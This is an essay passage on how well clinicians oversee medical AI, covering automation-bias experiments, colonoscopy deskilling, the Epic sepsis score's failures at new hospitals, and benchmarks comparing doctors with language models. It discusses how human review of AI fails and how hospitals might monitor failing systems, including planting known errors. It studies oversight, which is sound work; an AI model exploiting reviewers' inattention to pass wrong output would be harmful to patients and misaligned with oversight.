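Forming a view takes the most work, so it is the easiest step to skip. An AI answer already on the screen can also act as an anchor, pulling the reviewer's judgement towards it. An eye-tracking experiment with mammograms (breast X-rays) showed this effect. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists' median sensitivity fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so many never gathered the evidence that would have contradicted the AI.

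Reviewers see what the AI suggested but may not think of what it left out. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave several AI systems, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the evidence from real hospital admissions in the order it had become available. In most of their failures, the systems omitted urgent actions or settled on a diagnosis too early. In 96 heart admissions, 55 percent of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. A doctor who checked only the final diagnosis would have approved all of those runs.

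Reviewers can check an AI's output against the case only if they have information that didn't come from the AI. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a test case about a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, and cited an electrical test of her muscles that was not in the case. A doctor could catch this error by looking for the test in the case, but not if they had only a summary written by the same AI, because the summary would include the invented result.

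A reviewer who disagrees with the AI has to decide which of them is wrong. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology trainees read mammograms, saw an AI's assessment and could then revise their answers. Some trainees changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, which is a good reason. When they changed only their confidence, the most common reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves, so they felt surer without having found anything new in the image.

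Rejecting an output may not fix the problem if the AI then tries again. Chen and colleagues gave AI systems one of two kinds of feedback after each system's first error. Simply telling a system to reconsider fixed 25 percent of the errors, while explaining the problem and giving the right action fixed 74 percent. But the systems made new, potentially unsafe decisions after 30 percent of the detailed corrections, compared with 20 percent of the simple instructions to reconsider. A reviewer therefore also has to check the revised plan, which takes more time.

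Time pressure probably makes every step worse, though the main experiments did not test it. Doctors in the heart-sound experiment described below could replay each recording as often as they liked, and those in the trial of written cases had more than twelve minutes per case. Both groups still missed errors, so giving clinicians more time would not solve the whole problem.

### Wrong advice from a system that seemed reliable

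*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image was shown with a rating that the radiologists believed came from an AI, though the AI was simulated. The first ten simulated ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

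| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The right-hand column shows the catch rate. The middle column shows that all three groups misrated roughly a fifth of the images that the AI had rated correctly. By the formula for reviewed answers, the very experienced radiologists would improve on an AI only if it were less than about 72 percent accurate, and the inexperienced ones only if it were less than about 49 percent accurate.

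These figures are probably too pessimistic for ordinary practice. An AI that gave wrong ratings for 30 percent of images would be a poor product, and the researchers chose its errors instead of letting them arise from difficult images. But the experiment shows that experience reduces the problem without removing it.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, tested nine readers who looked for bulging arteries on brain scans. Experience seemed to protect readers completely. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings "unremarkable", down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the AI. This is weak evidence that experts are immune, because the study had so few readers at each level and Dratsch and colleagues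 found that experts missed more than half of the AI's errors.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to such errors in a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, 2026). The 44 doctors, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations, including the ALS suggestion.

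Doctors who received only sound advice scored 84.9 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who received partly wrong advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 percent with partly wrong advice.

The second group's average understates the effect of a wrong recommendation because it includes three cases in which the AI's advice was sound. If these doctors did as well as the others on those three cases, they scored about 62 percent on the three with errors. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70 percent of participants did, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably even larger.

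The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none. A model that is usually right may still help doctors on average, even if they sometimes follow its mistakes. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both effects. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it may also give doctors more reason to stop checking, and they would then be more likely to miss the mistakes that remain.

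### An AI that got steadily worse

A software fault or a change in the patient population can also make a good tool unreliable, and hospitals often assume that the clinicians using it will notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested this assumption in an experiment, published as *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (npj Digital Medicine, November 2026).

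The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in testing, but they had set its answers by hand so that it got worse with each block of ten recordings. In the last block, every answer was wrong and the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, which was a further clue that something had broken.

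| Block | AI's accuracy | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 60% | Above 60%, but below their unaided level |
| 3 | 50% | Above 50%, but below their unaided level |
| 4 | 0% | 58.3%, again below their unaided level |

In the first block, the AI was good, and participants' final answers were less accurate than its own. By the formula, they must have overridden at least a tenth of its right answers. In the last block, the AI was always wrong, so the participants' accuracy equals their catch rate, 58 percent. That is only eight percentage points better than tossing a coin, which would have caught half of the errors because there were only two possible answers.

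Few participants realised that the AI had got worse. Afterwards 6 of the 48 mentioned it unprompted, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, although by then the AI was wrong every time.

Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's and could then revise it. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think through the case before the AI can influence them. It did not help here. In the last block, this group's final answers were 52 percent correct, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first, though that gap could be due to chance because scores varied a lot between participants.

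The participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer did not become less accurate on their own over the experiment, but they gave up many right answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own answers fell earlier than their trust in the AI, which suggests that they took the growing disagreement as a sign that they were getting worse. They were never told the correct answers, so they had little way of knowing who was wrong. Clinicians often have the same problem, because the true diagnosis may emerge weeks later or never.

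Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards under which oversight could count as successful. The person and the AI together could do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad. The researchers caution that real faults are usually subtler than a fall to zero, and that doctors normally have a patient in front of them as well as a sound recording. Subtler faults would be harder to notice, but information from the patient would make some errors easier to catch.

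### Evidence from real clinics

Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias, because participants know that no patient will suffer if they are wrong. The evidence from clinics is thin and mixed. Chen and colleagues cite one deployment in which 67 of 115 actively harmful AI recommendations ended up in the final clinical notes. Clinicians kept out the other 42 percent, a catch rate in the range that Dratsch and colleagues found for experienced radiologists. Recommendations in the notes do not always reach the patient, so the number of people harmed may have been much smaller.

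However, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which specialists did not appear to copy the AI's assessments. The researchers compared notes by doctors whose patients had used the chatbot with notes by other doctors. A classifier trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and the notes did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests ordered or treatment plans. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the doctors kept using their own judgement. The result does suggest that doctors don't adopt everything an AI writes, but the comparison could miss occasional copying, and it did not measure what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

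### Whether reviewers lose the skill

Reviewers check the AI against their own judgment, so any loss of skill would make them catch fewer of its errors. The most-discussed evidence of such deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, looking for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

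*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 percent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 percent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

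The study was observational. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 in periods of about the same length. Patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas to find.

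The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They also noted that the later group included more men, who have adenomas more often. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review for the American College of Gastroenterology, Zhou (2025) replies that other differences between the patients probably remained. Zhou adds that the study did not record withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends looking while drawing the camera back out. Doctors who hurry find less, so the fall could reflect faster withdrawal rather than a loss of skill.

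Three further results make the deskilling explanation less certain. The fall was largest at the two centres with the highest rates beforehand, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, and these are the adenomas that matter most. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, less than they had found without it a few months earlier, though the difference was not significant after adjustment. If the later patients had fewer adenomas, that could explain both low rates without any deskilling.

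Budzyń and colleagues suggest a different interpretation of the last result, that doctors may have become so used to the AI that they performed worse without it. This would make AI look better than it is in trials that compare doctors working with and without it. They also argue that experts' skills were unlikely to change for unrelated reasons within a few months. But if those skills are so stable, it is also harder to believe that AI eroded them so quickly. A loss of attention or motivation, which they also propose, seems more plausible and might be easier to reverse.

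*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a longer study, found no decline. A Japanese centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms and tracked detection from 2021 to 2023. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, with similar patients matched across the two kinds of room. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others stayed about the same. This study was also observational and covered only one centre, so it does not rule out deskilling elsewhere. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a more recent trial, still describes as scarce the evidence on whether AI improves or erodes doctors' skills over time.

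Trainees may be at greater risk, because they could come to depend on AI before they acquire the skill. Bihorac describes a Chinese trial that analyzed results from 389 medical students. Some used an AI that gave answers on request, some used one that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers, and some worked without AI. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, all the students tried one difficult case. Of those who had used the questioning AI, 24.6 percent made the right diagnosis, compared with 14.4 percent of those who could get answers and 9 percent of those who had worked without AI. A single case is a weak test, but the students who could get answers from an AI did no worse than those who had worked without one.

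### What might keep reviewers alert

The most popular remedy is to have clinicians commit to an opinion before they see the AI's. Bihorac reports that a review by W. Michael Brode in JAMA Internal Medicine recommends this. The reasoning is sound, since it prevents the AI from acting as an anchor, but the practice did not help in the heart-sound experiment and made no significant difference in the trial by Everett and colleagues. Reviewers who decide first can still abandon their opinion once they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that deciding first might preserve diagnostic skill, but nobody has yet shown this, and it takes extra time in every case.

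An AI's explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, even though it is supposed to help the reviewer see why the AI might be wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites research in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors. It also cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not undo the harm from biased AI advice.

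Explanations may work better when reviewers can check them. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared how doctors judged answers from two models. One only set out its reasoning, while the other, OpenAI's o3, also showed how it had used tools to reach its answer. With the first model, doctors trusted a wrong answer in 67 cases and distrusted a right one in 37. Such mistakes were significantly less common with o3. When doctors found circular logic or invented facts in o3's reasoning, they nearly always rejected its final answer. The study measured what doctors said they would rely on, so it is unclear whether they would check the steps as carefully on a busy ward.

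The Radiological Society of North America reports that Dratsch has suggested showing the probability of each AI output. This should direct attention to doubtful cases if the AI is less confident when it is wrong, which may not be true of a broken system. Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing confidence had no significant benefit on average. A general accuracy figure can do harm. Schlicker and colleagues think that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent may have led their participants to trust the AI for too long.

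A system can hide the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more disease. They may have taken the missing answer as a sign that the patient was well. If so, a message saying that the AI could not assess the case might be safer than showing nothing, but this would need testing.

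The trial by Qazi and colleagues shows that bad AI advice can still mislead doctors after a 20-hour training course. The trial couldn't measure how much the course helped, because every participant took it. Simple warnings do not seem to be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research in which clinicians followed wrong advice about chest X-rays even after hearing that the system was unreliable. A better test would randomly assign some clinicians to training in which they practise on real AI errors and learn straight away which ones they missed.

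Reviewers of an accurate AI seldom see an error. If a system is right 98 percent of the time and a doctor approves 50 outputs a day, about one will be wrong, and the doctor may get used to finding nothing. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026), a commentary on the heart-sound experiment, proposes that organisations plant known errors among the real outputs and measure how many the reviewers catch. If a hospital's reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 46 and 74 percent.

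Planting errors is a good way to measure how well reviewers catch them, since the experiments in this section used the same method. None of those experiments tested whether it keeps reviewers alert. Reviewers who expect planted errors might reject more correct answers, so a hospital would have to track wrongful overrides as well. It would also need a reliable way to remove every planted error that a reviewer missed before it could affect a patient.

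Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to notice a failing system, because they can follow it over many patients. Having doctors decide before they see the AI's answer could help hospitals and developers do this, even if it doesn't help the doctors. Suppose doctors classify heart sounds correctly 80 percent of the time on their own, and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They would agree on 74 percent of recordings with an AI that was 90 percent accurate, but on only 20 percent with one that was always wrong. A hospital that recorded doctors' first answers could see agreement fall across its staff and switch the system off, even if no doctor had noticed a problem.

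## Whether people do better on unfamiliar cases

Even an inattentive reviewer would be worth having if clinicians did much better than AI on unusual cases, where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Clinicians might do better for two reasons. They might generalise better, reasoning more soundly than a model given the same facts about an unfamiliar case. They might also have facts the model lacks, because they can talk to the patient and examine them. An experiment that gives a doctor and a model the same text can test only whether doctors generalise better.

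### How a model can be both wrong and confident

A classifier learns a boundary between, say, healthy and infected lungs. Its confidence usually reflects how far a case lies from that boundary, not how closely the case resembles the training data.

Suppose a very simple model gives each chest X-ray a whiteness score, *x*, because infected lungs look whiter, and calculates the probability of pneumonia as

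*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(*x* − 5)))

On the scanner that produced the training images, a typical healthy lung scores 4, which gives a 12 percent probability of infection, and a typical infected lung scores 6, which gives 88 percent. The hospital then buys a scanner whose brighter images add 4 to every score. The healthy lung now scores 8, and the model gives it a 99.8 percent probability of infection. The probability is this high even though no training image looked like this one, because the formula gives more extreme probabilities the further a case lies from the boundary. Real classifiers use far more features and can still fail in this way.

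A model that chooses among several diseases normally assigns probabilities that add up to 100 percent across the diseases on its list, so it cannot assign any probability to a disease missing from the list. If a new infection looks a little like pneumonia and nothing like the other options, the model may report pneumonia with near certainty.

The new scanner is an example of changed equipment, and changes in practice can cause similar errors. A model can also fail on a new kind of patient. A sepsis score may have learned that infection raises the number of white blood cells, so it could underestimate the danger to a chemotherapy patient whose bone marrow can't make them. Diseases absent from the training data are a rarer problem but can affect many people at once. For example, an X-ray classifier trained in 2019 had no label for Covid-19.

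A model can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has little to do with the disease. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first sepsis score sold by Epic, the medical-records company, counted antibiotic orders among its predictors. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a score that relies on those orders can look accurate on past records but be of little use for patients whose infection nobody suspects yet.

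### The Epic sepsis score

Epic released the score in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their hospital's patients and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. MedCity News (2021) reports, slightly inaccurately, that the score classified patients correctly 63 percent of the time. It also reports that the score set off alerts for nearly a fifth of all hospitalised patients but identified only 7 percent of the sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed.

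The researchers found that the score performed substantially worse than Epic had claimed, but part of the gap came from differing definitions of sepsis rather than unfamiliar patients. Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition, so the score was partly predicting something other than what the team measured. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

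Results also varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, so the same product was worse than guessing in one test and fairly good in another.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had each tuned it. It did better than the first version at all four. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's alert threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

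| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (score out of 100) | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

With these thresholds, a score of 20 would set off an alert only in Michigan. A doctor who moved from Michigan to Cleveland would have to relearn what a 20 means, so a reviewer's experience with the tool may not transfer any better than the tool itself. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital using the model test it locally. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

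The Epic studies are good evidence that a model can fail at a new hospital. But the clinicians could also see the patients, so the studies are not evidence that a doctor would have generalised better from the same numbers. When a nurse noticed that someone looked grey and confused, and a doctor ordered antibiotics, they were using information that the model received only through the order.

### Tests that give doctors and models the same facts

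Script concordance tests, which medical schools have used for decades, measure how a new fact changes someone's view of a case. Suppose a woman suddenly becomes breathless and her doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung. The doctor then learns that she has just taken a 14-hour flight, or something irrelevant, such as that her sister has eczema. The test-taker says how much more or less likely each fact makes a clot, and gets credit for agreeing with a panel of experts.

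Liam McCoy and colleagues put 750 such questions to ten language models in a 2025 study in NEJM AI. They compared the answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in training) and 300 fully qualified attending physicians. OpenAI's o3 scored highest of the models, at 67.8 percent, according to the PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* The stronger models matched or beat the students on several exams but did not reach the level of senior residents or attendings. The models tended to change their estimates too much. The Gateway's *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds* reports that they treated irrelevant details as important about 90 percent of the time.

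This study is the best evidence for the first claim, because the doctors and the models worked from the same text. The models are also unlikely to have been trained on the answers, since nine of the ten question sets were previously unreleased, according to the study's preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*. However, the marking rewards agreement with experts, which favors other experts, and a panel can be wrong. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

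Another kind of test removes the answer a model might recognise. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, started with 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They replaced the right option, such as "Reassurance", with "None of the other answers", and kept the 68 questions where a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct answer. All six models did worse. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, fell from 93 to 84 percent, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 96 to 79 percent. Llama 3.3, an older kind of model that does not reason at length by default, fell from 81 to 43 percent.

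Bedi and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on familiar patterns. This is probably right, but rejecting every option is also harder than recognising a good one. The study shows a weakness in the models, but it tested no doctors on the altered questions, so it does not show that people lack that weakness.

In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of this kind on 17 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They took real, complex cases from the journal JAMA and removed the right diagnosis from the answer options, leaving three wrong ones. GPT-5.2 chose "None of the Above" about half the time and a wrong diagnosis otherwise. When "I don't know" replaced "None of the Above", GPT-5.2 chose it in only 25 percent of cases, and when the option was "I need assistance", in 20 percent. Within several model families, larger models were better at finding the right answer when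 it was present, but the gap between that ability and their ability to reject wrong answers was wider.

A model may have learned from exam questions that one of the listed diagnoses is always right, which would itself be a shortcut. The same model might indicate uncertainty more readily in free conversation, without a list. Guo and colleagues also tested no doctors. But their result is evidence against relying on a model to flag the cases that need a clinician, which matters for any rule that sends only uncertain cases to a reviewer.

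### Real questions from clinics

In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test from 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much good or harm they would do. A model's advice counted as potentially causing severe harm if it included a very dangerous action or left out a vital one.

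*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* reports that this happened in up to 22.2 percent of cases in the first version of the study, which covered 31 models. A 2026 revision tested newer models, along with clinical tools that look up medical literature before answering, and found rates from 2.9 to 24.6 percent. Doing nothing would have carried a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases. More than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

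These rates describe what could happen if someone followed the advice and added nothing to it. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automatic marking was strict and often counted an action as missing when the model's advice only implied it.

The study's most relevant evidence on unfamiliar cases comes from 1,000 variants of the original cases. Specialists chose changes that should not affect the recommendations, such as an extra item of medical history. Every model did worse on the variants, though the performance of tools that look things up fell less than that of the general models. This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' finding about irrelevant details, and it comes from real questions and more recent models. The doctors in the study saw only the original cases, so again we can't compare the models with people.

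Those doctors were 101 US generalists, who each wrote plans for six patients. They did better with GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, than with only conventional resources, but still worse than leading models working alone. So when generalists and models had the same facts, the generalists' plans were no safer than the models'. Specialists might have done better, but they wrote the marking scheme.

The doctors made some good recommendations that the AI had left out. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the doctors had added everything the AI suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have beaten both the doctors' plans and the AI's advice in those conversations. Reviewers need this kind of advantage to improve on an AI that performs better than they do. But the calculation may overstate the benefit of combining them, because joining any two lists tends to raise the score when most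 errors are omissions.

A second AI may provide some of the same help. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than models from a single company that reviewed their own work. They think this is because different companies' models make partly different mistakes. If a second reading of the same text were the only reason to have a human reviewer, another model could eventually do that job.

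Doctors might have an advantage when a patient's record contains little information, but studies disagree. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 models, published in April 2026. With full information, the models gave the correct final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time, according to TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. But more than 80 percent of the time, they failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider before the answer is clear.

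The emergency cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study suggest the opposite. OpenAI's o1 outperformed the doctors most clearly at triage, when least was known about the patients. By admission, when a full set of results was available, the gap was no longer statistically significant, as allenlimd points out in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*. allenlimd adds that five of the study's six experiments compared o1 with doctors' scores from earlier publications instead of testing both on the same cases.

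Both results could be true if models are good at guessing the most likely diagnosis from little evidence but poor at listing all the other conditions a doctor needs to rule out. In that case, a doctor reviewing an early AI diagnosis should spend less time checking whether it is plausible and more time looking for dangerous alternatives that are missing.

### Rare and difficult diagnoses

Doctors are weakest on diseases they have rarely seen, and the evidence on these diseases goes against the first claim. Much of it is based on case conferences that the *New England Journal of Medicine* has published since 1923, in which an expert reasons aloud about a real patient. According to Harvard Medical School, Arjun Manrai, who helped build an AI system to solve these cases, calls them "extremely challenging, filled with distractions and red herrings".

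*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley and colleagues, 2025) presents that system, Dr. CaBot, which combines o3 with a search tool for medical abstracts. *More Robust Medical Diagnoses* reports that it ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 of the cases, compared with 24 percent for 20 internists. The internists' figure appears to be McDuff and colleagues' result for doctors who had search tools and worked on a smaller set of cases.

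In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft made the task more like a consultation. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A separate model has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a specific question or test order. It makes up plausible results for tests that the original doctors never ordered, because replying "not available" would hint at a wrong line of inquiry.

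Twenty-one generalists from the US and UK, with a median of 12 years' experience, tried the 56 newest cases. They were right 19.9 percent of the time, and the best reached 41 percent. o3 with a simple prompt was right in 78.6 percent of all 304 cases. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has o3 play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis. At its most accurate setting, MAI-DxO reached 85.5 percent.

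One patient in the set had drunk hand sanitiser while in hospital for alcohol withdrawal. o3 alone settled early on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel version considered toxins available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser and got the diagnosis right for $795. Both versions used the same model, so the error came from sticking with an early idea, as doctors also do, rather than from missing knowledge.

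The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. Nori and colleagues barred them from using search engines, partly because the cases are online, and generalists would normally refer such patients to a specialist. The set also included no healthy patients, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone might do well on these cases but would be dangerous in an ordinary clinic.

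Results from hospital records of rare diseases are more mixed. *A phenotype-based AI pipeline outperforms human experts in differentially diagnosing rare diseases* compared 50 physicians with PhenoBrain, software that works from the signs and symptoms in a patient's record. PhenoBrain included the right disease in its first three suggestions in 61 percent of cases, compared with 47 percent for the physicians, or 51 percent when they could use outside help, and 32 percent for ChatGPT. In cardiology, however, the physicians beat PhenoBrain by 58 percent to 40 percent, with or without outside help, so a reviewer could be useful in some specialties even when the software does better on average. Senior physicians did not do significantly better than junior ones, which suggests that ordinary experience helps little with diseases that physicians rarely see.

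Buckley and colleagues also tested a GPT-5.4 version of CaBot on the cases of 72 patients whose doctors had applied to the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people who still lack a diagnosis after extensive tests. CaBot named the specific disease or gene in 46 cases (64 percent) using only the referral letters.

For most of these patients, though, the answer counted as correct was only the network's best hypothesis from reading the records. CaBot named the disease or gene for 13 of the 26 patients whom the network had examined and diagnosed. No doctors tried to diagnose patients from the same letters for comparison. Still, these patients' own doctors had failed to find an explanation, so correct suggestions in half of such cases would be valuable if someone could tell which suggestions were correct.

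### Whether a published puzzle is unfamiliar to a model

A rare disease that a doctor has never seen may be quite familiar to a language model trained on hundreds of reports about it. Systems that search the literature depend even less on their training data. *AI agents in clinical practice* describes one such system, DeepRare, which matches a patient's features and genetic variants against guidelines and genomic databases. Most of the comparisons on rare diseases therefore test how much medical knowledge the doctor and the AI can draw on, rather than how well they handle something new to both. Nori and colleagues accept this, and ask whether it is fairer to compare an AI with one physician or with a whole hospital team.

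Memorised answers to particular cases probably explain little of the models' lead. Most of Nori and colleagues' 56 newest cases appeared after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older ones. Wu and colleagues kept most of their cases private. When they deliberately trained models on the public cases, scores rose to nearly perfect on those cases but not on the private ones. None of the models they were evaluating showed this pattern.

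A published diagnostic case can be easier than a real patient, even if the model has never read it. The journal chooses cases that someone eventually solved and that others can learn from, and the write-up contains enough clues to reach the answer. These case conferences leave out patients whose illness was never explained and patients whose records contain someone else's blood results.

None of these studies covers a disease new to medicine, for which neither the doctor nor the model has anything to recall or look up. In late 2019, doctors recognised that some patients in Wuhan had an unusual pneumonia, partly because they could take samples, talk to colleagues and notice that several patients had been to the same market. An AI that could do the same things might have recognised it too, but one that could only classify an X-ray could not have.

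### What the clinician knows and the model does not

The second claim has better support, but it applies to fewer reviewers than people often assume. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists read X-rays more accurately when they had the patient's history, which the AI lacked. A radiologist who has the same scan and notes as the AI, and never meets the patient, doesn't have this advantage, and neither does a doctor who approves a drafted message from the record alone.

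AI systems are also getting better at collecting facts themselves. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists two trials in which Google systems interviewed actors playing patients over text chat. In the first, the AI's leading diagnosis was right in 78 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for primary care doctors. In the second, the actors could also share skin photographs, heart tracings and documents. The AI's first three diagnoses included the right one in 80 percent of cases, compared with 68 percent for the doctors.

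The doctors were not used to consulting by text chat, and the format ruled out physical examination and nonverbal cues, which are much of what they gain from seeing a patient in person. Still, the trials suggest that AI can ask good questions too. For now, clinicians' most secure advantage seems to be that they can see, feel or smell things nobody has written down.

The evidence suggests that clinicians do better than AI on some kinds of unfamiliar cases, but not all. Senior doctors were better than models from 2024 and early 2025 at judging how much a new fact matters, but testing is needed to show whether this still holds for current models. On rare diseases with a published literature, the AI usually does better than an individual doctor. In any kind of unfamiliar case, a clinician who has met the patient may know something decisive.

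### Whether a reviewer can recognise an unfamiliar case

Any advantage reviewers have on unfamiliar cases is most useful if they can recognize those cases. This is easiest when the patient is of a kind the model wasn't trained on. A doctor can see that a patient is a child or is having chemotherapy, and can give less weight to the output of a model trained on other people. To do this, the doctor has to know who was in the training data. Hospitals could show that information on the screen next to the output.

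Changed equipment is harder to allow for. A radiologist may know that the scanner is new but cannot tell from one image whether the change has affected the model. In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, few participants realised that the AI had got worse. Someone who compares the model's results from before and after the change is much more likely to spot the problem.

Shortcuts are very hard to detect in a single case. A sepsis alert looks the same whether it was triggered by the patient's falling blood pressure or by an antibiotic order, and if the patient does have sepsis, the reviewer will count the alert as a success. Researchers had to study many patients, and look specifically at those whose sepsis clinicians had missed, to find how little the first Epic score added.

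A new disease may at first look like a known one, such as pneumonia, and both the model and the doctor may misdiagnose it. The doctor is more likely to discover the mistake, because the patient comes back or fails to respond to treatment. But this depends on follow-up, and a reviewer who approves an output and moves on to the next patient does not follow up.

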